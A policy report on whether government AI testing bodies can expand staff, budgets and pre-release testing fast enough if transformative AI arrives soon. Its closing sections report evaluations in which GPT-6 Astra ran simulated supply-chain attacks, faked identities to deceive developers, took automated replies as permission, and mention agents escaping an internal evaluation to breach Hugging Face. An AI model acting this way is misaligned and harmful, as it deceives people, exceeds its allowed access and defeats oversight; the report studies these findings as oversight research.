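# Can government capacity to oversee AI grow fast enough if transformative AI comes soon?

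## What the question asks and which government bodies it concerns

Government oversight of advanced AI depends on a few technical bodies, most of them founded since 2023, that test AI models and advise officials on the risks. Each has between a few dozen and a few hundred staff. They examine frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at their release) from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which bring out stronger models every few months.

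In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks worldwide. Britain's testing body released its own findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. By mid-year the US government had put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Jade Leung, the British body's chief technology officer, told the reporters that the speed of the technology relative to governments kept her up at night.

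Can such bodies become large, skilled and well-informed enough if AI begins to transform the economy within a few years? The answer depends a good deal on what one counts as capacity and when one expects governments to need it.

### State AI capacity

*AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) defines state capacity as "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". State AI capacity is the narrower ability of a government to understand, test and act on advanced AI, and it has four parts.

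- Staff: people who can design and run tests on a frontier model and interpret the results.
- Money: budgets for salaries, computing power and outside research.
- Access: the chance to examine models, preferably before release, and to learn how developers built them.
- Authority: the legal power to demand information, to impose conditions on a developer or to stop a release.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, instead divides the subject by function into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. The four parts are the capacity a government needs to perform these functions.

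A government body can be strong in one part of capacity and weak in another, and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is the clearest case. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as small but widely credited with some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on models at OpenAI. Nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before the model went offline, and Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over among themselves. The US government plainly had authority in this episode and used it, but the people who understood the model best had hardly any.

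### The four bodies

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests leading models before and after release, studies safeguards, and informs ministers and allied governments. It has no regulatory power and works with developers by agreement.

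CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It evaluates American and foreign models but cannot compel a developer to submit one. It also has no statute of its own, though a bill to put it into law cleared the House Science Committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

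The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which established it in early 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. Developers that sign the Act's Code of Practice write a safety framework, as well as a report on each of their riskiest models, and send some of these documents to the Office.

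The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's internet regulator and answers to a commission of the Communist Party. It dates from 2011 and took its present form in 2014. It runs the filing regime, under which providers must register algorithms and generative AI services with the state and undergo review before some public launches. It can also order providers to change or close a service.

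Among these four bodies, those with more legal authority do not always have more access to AI models. The EU AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but The Star reports that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. This is partly because most frontier developers are American. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) expect Europe to continue to have less insight into the most advanced models than Washington for that reason.

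Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to compel, but Leung also advises the British prime minister on AI, and UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI. It also has several times the budget. A government can therefore make up for some missing legal power by placing its evaluators close to decision-makers, though this arrangement lasts only as long as the decision-makers want it.

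### Testing reach

Testing reach is the share of frontier models that a government body tests, and how deeply and how early it tests them. It is easier to observe than overall capacity because developers and governments often disclose that a test took place.

Share, depth and timing need not improve together. The Star reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. But the institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train and create their top models. They can show that a model gives dangerous answers under pressure, but they are much less able to explain why or to predict whether the next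 version will do the same.

Wide reach also does not guarantee that anyone acts on the findings. UK AISI passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. This process seems to work as long as both sides are willing to take part.

### Transformative AI and the meaning of "fast enough"

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Winter and Bullock use nearly the same definition but also compare the change to the agricultural revolution. Because the definition is based on effects and not on the kind of system that produces them, a government could be partway through the change before its experts agreed that it had begun.

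Short timelines is the view that transformative AI, or AI that automates AI research, is likely within about five years. The definition includes automated research because it could speed up all later AI progress. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, argued in the essay series *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* that automating AI research could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of AI speeding up its own development and expects challenges that existing institutions are not equipped to address. This account warrants some caution because OpenAI is a developer describing its own field. Winter and Bullock assume only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, so a reader who doubts short timelines can still accept much of their case for building capacity.

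Government capacity grows fast enough if adequate oversight exists by the time society needs it. The date when oversight is ready depends on when a government starts in earnest and how long it takes to build the capacity. A government that starts in 2027 and needs three years will be ready in 2030, which is soon enough if the need arises in 2031 but not if it arises in 2029. To be ready by 2029, it would have to start a year earlier or build the capacity in two years. Much of the dispute is about how much faster governments can build it.

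Pahlka cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, that a federal rule takes four years on average to go through public notice and comment. At that rate, a rule begun at the end of 2026 would be ready at the end of 2030. Authority can therefore lag years behind money and staff unless Congress or the president finds a quicker route.

The date by which governments need enough capacity to oversee AI and the date by which they will have it can both shift. They need it before transformative AI arrives, because tests, secure channels and legal powers have to work by then. That deadline would move later if developers slowed down. The standard of adequacy also rises as models become more capable, so a government body can grow every year and still fall further behind. For example, a team that can judge how readily a chatbot gives out weapons instructions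 may not be able to judge a system that carries out a long cyberattack by itself.

### The two positions

On one view, governments start slowly but can surge once the danger is clear, expanding their capacity within months, much faster than ordinary budget and hiring cycles allow. Aschenbrenner, who holds a strong version of this view, expects the US national security establishment to take charge as the stakes become obvious, with some form of government project to build human-level or stronger AI by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no start-up could handle superintelligence. Charlie Bullock takes a milder view in an interview with Transformer. He describes legislation as long lulls broken by short bursts of activity and thinks a frightening incident could set off the next burst.

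Some evidence supports this view. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023 and announced a new institute later that year. The House committee's bill on CAISI came less than three months after the Mythos announcement, and Bullock attributes the new interest in Congress partly to the confused response to that model. Waiting also has an advantage, since a government that acts later knows more about what it is regulating. Winter and Bullock cite a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

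Winter and Bullock draw a different lesson from the same uncertainty. They would hold back on detailed rules but start building the capacity to regulate immediately, at almost any cost, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years. On the opposing view, talent, politics and dependence on developers limit what a rapid build-up can achieve. Each may act as a ceiling, meaning a limit on capacity that more money alone does not lift.

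On talent, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that most of the relevant expertise lies outside the US government, and that federal hiring typically takes months where a crisis would allow only days. On politics, the White House removed a new CAISI director four days into his tenure in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its assessments. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) quotes critics of the move who fear political control of the findings, but also reports the argument that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more funding. On dependence, Chatham House, the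 London foreign policy institute, observes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. A government could therefore increase funding quickly and still not know what a developer has seen in its own laboratory.

Both sides expect governments to act eventually, but they disagree about whether a government can acquire expertise, information and working procedures under pressure or must already have them. Winter and Bullock consider some regulation of a transformative technology with military uses inevitable, and they fear that an unprepared government will regulate harshly or incompetently. The export controls on Mythos and Fable are an awkward precedent for both sides, because the state intervened quickly but its own evaluators played only a marginal role.

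Chatham House finds that past crises seldom produced new mechanisms and more often activated existing ones. In 2016, for example, governments agreed the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a class of refrigerant gases, relatively quickly because a US-led draft had been ready for years. If AI follows this pattern, the size of any surge in oversight capacity will depend on what governments prepared beforehand, and today's small oversight bodies matter more than their budgets suggest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes one such preparation, a reserve corps of outside experts who already hold security clearances. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* adds that governments could raise their capacity by using AI themselves, and warns that agencies that delay may adopt it in a rush during a crisis, when mistakes are most likely.

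Both sides predict slow growth in quiet years, so it cannot settle the dispute. Payroll records, budgets and counts of tested models show the starting capacity and its ordinary rate of growth. Cost estimates give a target, and projections estimate when capacity might reach it. Testing the claim that capacity surges after shocks requires evidence from earlier crises and, more directly, from what governments did after the AI incidents of 2026, although a believer in surges can always reply that those incidents were too mild. China's filing regime is an example of rapid review by a state that can compel companies to comply. Evidence on pay, political control and what developers share bears on the limits to growth and whether money, law or urgency can lift them. Studies of AI tools matter to both sides because a small team that works several times faster needs fewer recruits.

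## Staff and budgets of government AI bodies, 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States have treated their testing bodies very differently since 2023. UK AISI and the taskforce that preceded it grew from one frontier AI researcher to more than 100 technical staff in under three years, but ministers then planned a flat budget to 2030. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of three years. These two cases cannot represent the EU AI Office or other countries' institutes, which may have grown at quite different rates.

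### Technical staff in Britain

UK AISI began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers funded it with an initial £100 million and modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

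The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants. When Hogarth arrived in June, only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had paused his doctorate to join in April and had three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had more than 50 years of combined experience, but gave no headcount. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years.

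On 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at over 30. The institute had therefore added a net total of at least two researchers a month, but needed to add about three a month to meet its target.

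The taskforce grew from one researcher to 23 in less than eight months, without a disaster to prompt it, which supports the view that governments can build capacity quickly. It had no exemption from the ordinary rules. The Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's, and DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest applied to its appointments. But it did have the prime minister's attention. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had just been running the domestic side of the prime minister's private office, and its researchers came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations. The taskforce thought such researchers were some of the hardest people in the world to hire, but two dozen is still a small number to find, so the episode is weaker evidence that a government could add several hundred at the same speed.

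By 2026 the team was much larger, though it is unclear when it reached its new size. In DSIT's annual report for the year to 31 March 2026, published that July, the department's top official wrote that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff (DSIT 2026). The AI Security Institute gave the number as "100+" on its website in June and as over 100 in November, when it also said it was scaling quickly. The figure is a minimum, so it could mean 101 people or 150, and its repetition in November is not evidence of a new count. The annual report is the better source for dating the figure because it covers a stated period.

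The institute had over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and over 100 technical staff in March 2026, a little more than a threefold rise in 22 months, or about 90 per cent a year. If "over 30" could mean up to 39 and "over 100" up to 149, growth was between 66 and 137 per cent a year. The two categories may also differ, since "technical staff" could include more engineers. If the institute passed 100 well before March 2026, it grew faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

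All these figures exclude policy, operations and strategy staff, so they understate the institute's total headcount. They count only the people who can test models, who are scarcer.

### The British budget

The £100 million announced in 2023 was a starting sum, and nothing in the announcement indicates that it was an annual budget. Working out how much of it was spent per year would require the accounts of the taskforce and the institute. Comparing the full sum with later annual figures therefore does not show that funding fell by a third.

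The annual budget figures are more reliable from 2025. In April 2025, DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year ending in March 2026. In June, the government's Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets several years ahead, gave it £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* counts this sum as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan.

In its research plans to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) spread the £240 million over four years from 2026/27, at £60 million a year. The £66 million for 2025/26 is not part of that total. The plan was therefore a cash cut of 9 per cent followed by three years without change. With inflation at 2 per cent, £60 million in the last of those years would buy what £56.5 million buys in the first. According to a footnote, the money is for "planned activity to maintain current operations".

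In the same plan, ministers increased funding for other research bodies. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, was to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and DSIT's total research budget was to grow faster than inflation. UK AISI's flat budget therefore looks like a decision about that body in particular, or at least a judgement that it had reached a suitable size.

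A team can keep nearly doubling every year only if its budget also grows, unless it started with a lot of unused money or can shift funds from grants and contracts to salaries. As of late 2025, the government had not planned for another doubling or a crisis. It changed its plan in October 2026, when it promised the institute a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

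### The American budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure is an upper limit. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the wording that Congress agreed, which allows "up to" $10 million for the centre out of at least $55 million for AI research and measurement across its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The House and Senate passed the bill in January 2026, more than three months after the fiscal year began.

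CAISI also received a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts half of the loan in each year, which brings its estimate of CAISI's working budget to about $15 million a year. The fund made the loan before the centre was renamed in 2025 and for a narrower purpose, mainly tools and tests to help federal agencies adopt AI safely. IFP includes it because the work overlaps with what the administration now wants from CAISI. That seems fair, but the loan covers only two years, after which the centre's budget falls back to $10 million a year unless Congress gives it more.

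For fiscal 2027 the president requested an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two senior NIST officials. IFP puts the request at $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. The base in both accounts is slightly more than the $10 million that Congress provided. Either figure would mean growth of about 150 per cent in a year. The extra money would fund rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of the state of AI progress.

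The administration prepared the request before the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as IFP points out, so it is not a response to the alarm over those models. It also came with a cut to the rest of NIST, where Gates and Szakal show laboratory funding falling 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's remit overlaps with the AI work of one of these laboratories, and CAISI would have fewer colleagues to call on if that laboratory shrank. The cut could therefore offset some of the expertise gained from the $17 million.

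Congress also has to approve the requested money before it can be spent. In June 2026 the House and Senate were still working on separate versions of the spending bill. Another House bill, which would put CAISI into law, provided for $20 million a year. In November ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million.

CAISI's budget puts a rough limit on its size. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, with nothing left for computing power or outside contracts. The requested $28 million would pay for 80. Real technical teams are probably well below these limits, judging by UK AISI. Its £66 million would pay for about 250 people at the same cost, but the institute claims only "over 100" technical staff, because it also pays for policy and operations staff, grants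 and research. However, CAISI can borrow staff who stay on other agencies' payrolls and would not appear in its budget.

The table brings the figures together with the kind of record behind each.

| Body | Date or financial year | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | June 2023 | 1 frontier AI researcher | Count |
| UK taskforce | 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding, not annual |
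| UK AISI | February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | Count |
| UK AISI | May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers | Minimum |
| UK AISI | By March 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Minimum |
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | Planned allocation |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Plan of October 2025, before the extra £120 million |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2024 | $10 million | Money from Congress |
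| CAISI | Fiscal 2025 | About $15 million | Money from Congress plus half of the loan |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | Money from Congress (an upper limit) plus half of the loan |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | President's request |

### How much more Britain spends

Some published comparisons put the British budget at almost six times that of CAISI, its American counterpart, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. Both ratios are correct for what they count, and they differ mainly in whether they include the loan.

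The British budget is 5.4 to 8.9 times CAISI's, depending on which figures are compared. Hürriyet Daily News converts £120 million to $161 million, or $1.34 to the pound, which makes £66 million about $89 million. That is 5.9 times a CAISI budget of $15 million, or "almost six", and 8.9 times the budget of $10 million without the loan. The lower British budget of £60 million is about $80 million, which is 5.4 times $15 million and eight times $10 million. The figure of one-eighth fits best with this last comparison.

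The ratio that includes the loan better reflects what CAISI had to spend in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the ratio without the loan is the better guide if Congress provides only its usual $10 million. If Congress granted the full request instead, the British budget would be about three times the American one, not counting any of the additional £120 million.

The gap looks far wider when spending is measured as a share of the government budget. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation to match Britain's share, more than 50 times CAISI's $15 million. This comparison shows how much priority each government gives to evaluation, but it is a poor measure of need, because testing a given model takes about the same number of people and the same computing power in either country.

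Comparing only CAISI and UK AISI overstates the gap between the American and British governments by an unknown amount, because other parts of the American government also work on AI. The $55 million that Congress set as a minimum for AI work across NIST is nearly two-thirds of UK AISI's £66 million. But most of it goes to research and measurement outside CAISI, and there is no reason to think that everyone it pays could test a frontier model. IFP also expects departments such as Energy and Homeland Security to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

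### What headcounts and budgets leave out

A headcount counts a new graduate the same as a former head of research at an AI developer. The British taskforce tried to account for this difference by adding up its researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI, which Hogarth called its core performance measure. The total rose from three years to more than 50, then 150, and reached 168 in January 2024. The taskforce had 23 researchers by then, so they averaged about seven years each, which is a lot for such a young field.

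A team of 23 adds 23 years of experience every year without hiring anyone, so part of the rise from 150 to 168 may only reflect the passing of time. The total also does not show whether the team has the right mix of skills, since 70 years of experience in machine learning do not make up for having no one who understands how to defend a power grid.

Part-time and borrowed staff make headcounts harder to interpret. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's first research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to design tests of social effects. David Krueger of Cambridge University helped set up the research programme and returned to academia after six months. An official count may include each of these people as one member of staff or omit them, and it rarely gives their hours or when they were due to leave.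 In a body of 20 or 30 people, a few such staff make up a large part of its capacity.

Staff totals do not show which posts are vacant. In February 2024 UK AISI was advertising for a head of engineering and for people to lead its teams on cyber risks and safeguards, two of the four areas it had chosen for its tests. A vacancy at that level can hold up a whole team. In June 2026 the institute had an interim director, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI had lost staff and that the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director. CAISI's budget had not changed during these departures, so budget figures alone would not have revealed them.

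The most serious gap in the budget figures is that governments do not always spend the money they announce. DSIT warns that its plans may not match final spending, since it can move money between years and take it away from programmes that underspend. In 2024–25 the department gave back £539 million because several programmes needed less than expected, including the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, according to its memorandum to Parliament (DSIT, 2025). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency alone lost £220 million of its budget for the year, which left it with £40 million. DSIT names no such return for UK AISI, but the agency's case shows how far a new research body's spending can lag behind its announced funding.

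Some apparent budget changes are only bookkeeping. In the same year DSIT moved £4.9 million for the institute from its administration budget to its capital budget, which in British accounts includes research and development. The move appears as a cut in one budget and an increase in the other, but it did not change the institute's total funding. The £66 million and £60 million in the research plans may also not be the institute's whole budget, because some of its costs could remain elsewhere in the accounts.

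Budget figures also leave out support in kind. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, over 20 times its annual budget, though it shares them with other users. CAISI would have to pay for computing power from its own funds or borrow it from another agency. By February 2024, UK AISI had also built a network of more than 20 partner organisations, some of which helped write its tests. Their work lets the institute do more but also makes it more dependent on people it does not employ.

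By November 2026 the AI Security Institute had moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The move may bring the institute closer to the centre of power, but it also breaks the budget series, because the £60 million a year to 2030 was in DSIT's plans.

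## How many frontier models governments tested before release

The number of models a testing body examines is a more direct measure of its capacity than its team or budget, because a body with a good team and a steady budget can still see few models. Public records show that UK AISI tested at least five flagship models before release between 2024 and 2026, two of them jointly with CAISI. Three more models have system cards (safety documents that developers publish with a model) that include UK AISI's findings. All eight models come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The true total is almost certainly higher, because UK AISI writes up only some of its tests and CAISI has published a total without naming the models. Any estimate of the share of models tested depends heavily on which models one counts.

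### The steps of a pre-deployment test

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can require developers to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements to test them. CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. UK AISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

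The developer then supplies a version of the model, usually close to the final one. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on the version they supply. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out, and an attacker may later find a way round the refusal. CAISI can also test in classified settings and bring in evaluators from other agencies.

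Capability tests measure what a model can do. Some are sets of expert questions, and others are long tasks in a sealed computer environment. For example, UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Evaluators repeat such a task many times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. UK AISI has also found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power, so a failure under a tight computing limit may understate the danger.

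In safeguard tests, evaluators try to get round a model's protections. They look in particular for a universal jailbreak, a general way past the model's safety rules. The time UK AISI needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, though every system remained vulnerable.

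Alignment tests check whether a model does harmful things without being asked, such as attacking computers that aren't part of its task. They are harder to interpret than the other tests because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Government evaluators report their findings to the developer, which can fix faults and may summarise the results in its system card. The developer then decides whether to release the model, and the evaluators have no vote. For GPT-6 Astra, an internal report on safeguards informed a recommendation by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

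How long evaluators have with a model is harder to establish. OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's alignment tests on Astra does not include the length of access. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days, only two of which included high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence in either direction, partly because it had so little time.

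OpenAI's own tests show why a few days may not be enough for testing. Its specialists had Astra attack a widely used web browser, and the model took 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. That one exercise would take more than half of a three-day window, though evaluators with enough computing power can run several tests at once.

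### A minimum count

The obvious way to measure how many frontier models governments tested is as a share of the flagship releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers since 2024. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI reports its tests against a list of those releases. The table shows the models that public records name. Most entries come from UK AISI's index of its own posts. The entries for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable rely on Transformer's descriptions of system cards. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra relies on OpenAI's account, as reported in Turkish by TRT Haber in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

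| Year | Model | Tester | Timing of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | UK AISI and CAISI | Before release |
| 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | UK AISI and CAISI | Before release |
| 2025 | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | CAISI | Early access, then attack tests after release |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | Not disclosed |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | Before release |
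| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | UK AISI | Anthropic kept this version from the public |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | UK AISI | Not disclosed |
| 2026 | Mythos and Fable (Anthropic) | UK AISI | Findings in the system card |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | UK AISI | Findings in the system card |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese developers) | UK AISI | After release |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 (Chinese developer) | UK AISI and CAISI | After release |
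| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | UK AISI | Before release |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | UK AISI | Before release |

There are five clear cases of governments testing a frontier model before release, two in 2024, one in 2025 and two in 2026. Three of the models are OpenAI's and two are Anthropic's. The system cards add three more models in 2026, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, if the findings in the cards came from tests before release. That assumption seems reasonable because developers normally publish the card on release day, but OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in the weeks after launch.

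Testing did not necessarily fall in 2025, even though that year has only one clear case. UK AISI published a report in December 2025 that drew on two years of evaluations, most of which it had never written up individually. It had also begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, nine months before the first model in the table.

UK AISI's index names no individual model from Google, Meta or xAI. Based on the index alone, those developers' releases count as "not disclosed" rather than "not tested", because a developer's own model card may record a test that the institute never wrote about. Google DeepMind and xAI also have agreements with CAISI, so some of their models may be among those it has tested without naming. Meta is not one of the five companies in CAISI's announcements up to May 2026, so there is less reason to assume its models were tested.

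### How the denominator changes the share

The share of OpenAI's recent models that governments tested before release depends heavily on which models are counted. The company released at least four GPT-6 models in the last four months of 2026. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The other two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked the two companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them.

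If Sol and Luna did not reach UK AISI in time, it tested two of these four releases before they came out. Those two were the most capable models, since Sol and Luna are cheaper alternatives to Astra. Counting GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI developed but held back, lowers the documented share to two in five, though there is no public information on whether any government tested that model. The share is therefore 40, 50 or 100 per cent, depending on which models are counted, and it covers only one developer over a few months.

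A count limited to the most capable models is probably the best guide to new dangers, which appear in those models first. It can miss dangers that depend on price and scale, since a cheaper model may reach far more users. Someone also has to decide which releases were the most capable yet, and developers have an interest in that decision.

A senior official told Politico that the US government's policy was to review every new frontier model before the companies shared it abroad. If the government followed this policy consistently, it would review nearly all frontier models from American developers. But the remark does not establish that the reviews finish before release, or that CAISI carries them out.

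Another possible denominator is every model that a developer uses internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work), and external deployment. A model can be dangerous before external deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

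A test before public release can come too late if the company is already using the model internally. When OpenAI announced in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, it was already using the model internally and had to pause some of that work to tighten security. CAISI has evaluated models that remained unreleased, so governments have some access at this stage, but nobody has published how much.

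### CAISI's total of more than 40

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers by 5 May 2026. This is the only official total for either body's work with developers, and it shows that American testing included many more evaluations than the few that became public. But the total can't be used to calculate the share of frontier models tested.

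The total counts evaluations, and one model can go through several, for instance for cyber and biological risks or at different points in its development. It includes tests done before and after release, as well as tests of models that were not on the market. NIST gives neither a breakdown nor a list. If developers had released 50 frontier models in the period, 40 evaluations could have covered 80 per cent of them if each model was tested once, or 20 per cent if each was tested four times. The share tested before release could be lower still.

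None of CAISI's announced agreements is with a Chinese developer, so it has evaluated Chinese models only after release. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, evaluators can examine it without the developer's help. By then the test cannot influence the release, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep them.

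Late access to Chinese models is less serious while they trail American ones. In July, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Tests of American models therefore give governments some warning of what freely available models will soon be able to do. But the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, so the warning time is shrinking, and governments would get no such warning if a Chinese model took the lead.

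### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented example of what a pre-release test can find. The institute built a test to see whether Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. AI models had recently carried out such attacks on real open-source projects.

The evaluators gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet by producing the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach a real system. The evaluators had also switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity.

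Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In some runs it invented identities to deceive developers, or made useful contributions to build trust before trying to insert malicious code. It also posted comments from fake accounts disputing correct security reviews.

These percentages come from UK AISI's results of 28 September, as reported by Help Net Security. The system card, published on 3 September, gives a figure of 12 per cent (60 of 499 samples). The two sources may cover different runs or define an attack differently, so the difference does not show that Astra's behaviour got worse during September. The card also reports that the behaviour appeared in 2 of 500 samples when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore prevented most of it, so the risk is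 greater for users who leave the limits of a task vague.

Astra often tried to ask for permission, which the two older models never did. It received only automated replies, including one with an instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main objection to the finding is that Astra often considered whether its environment was a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. A model that attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake is much less dangerous than the percentages suggest. UK AISI accepts this but notes that, in earlier security incidents, other developers' models described real parts of their environment as simulated and then attacked them. A model that reasons this way could do real damage by mistake. The finding is best read as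 evidence that Astra could behave this way outside the test, not as an estimate of how often it would.

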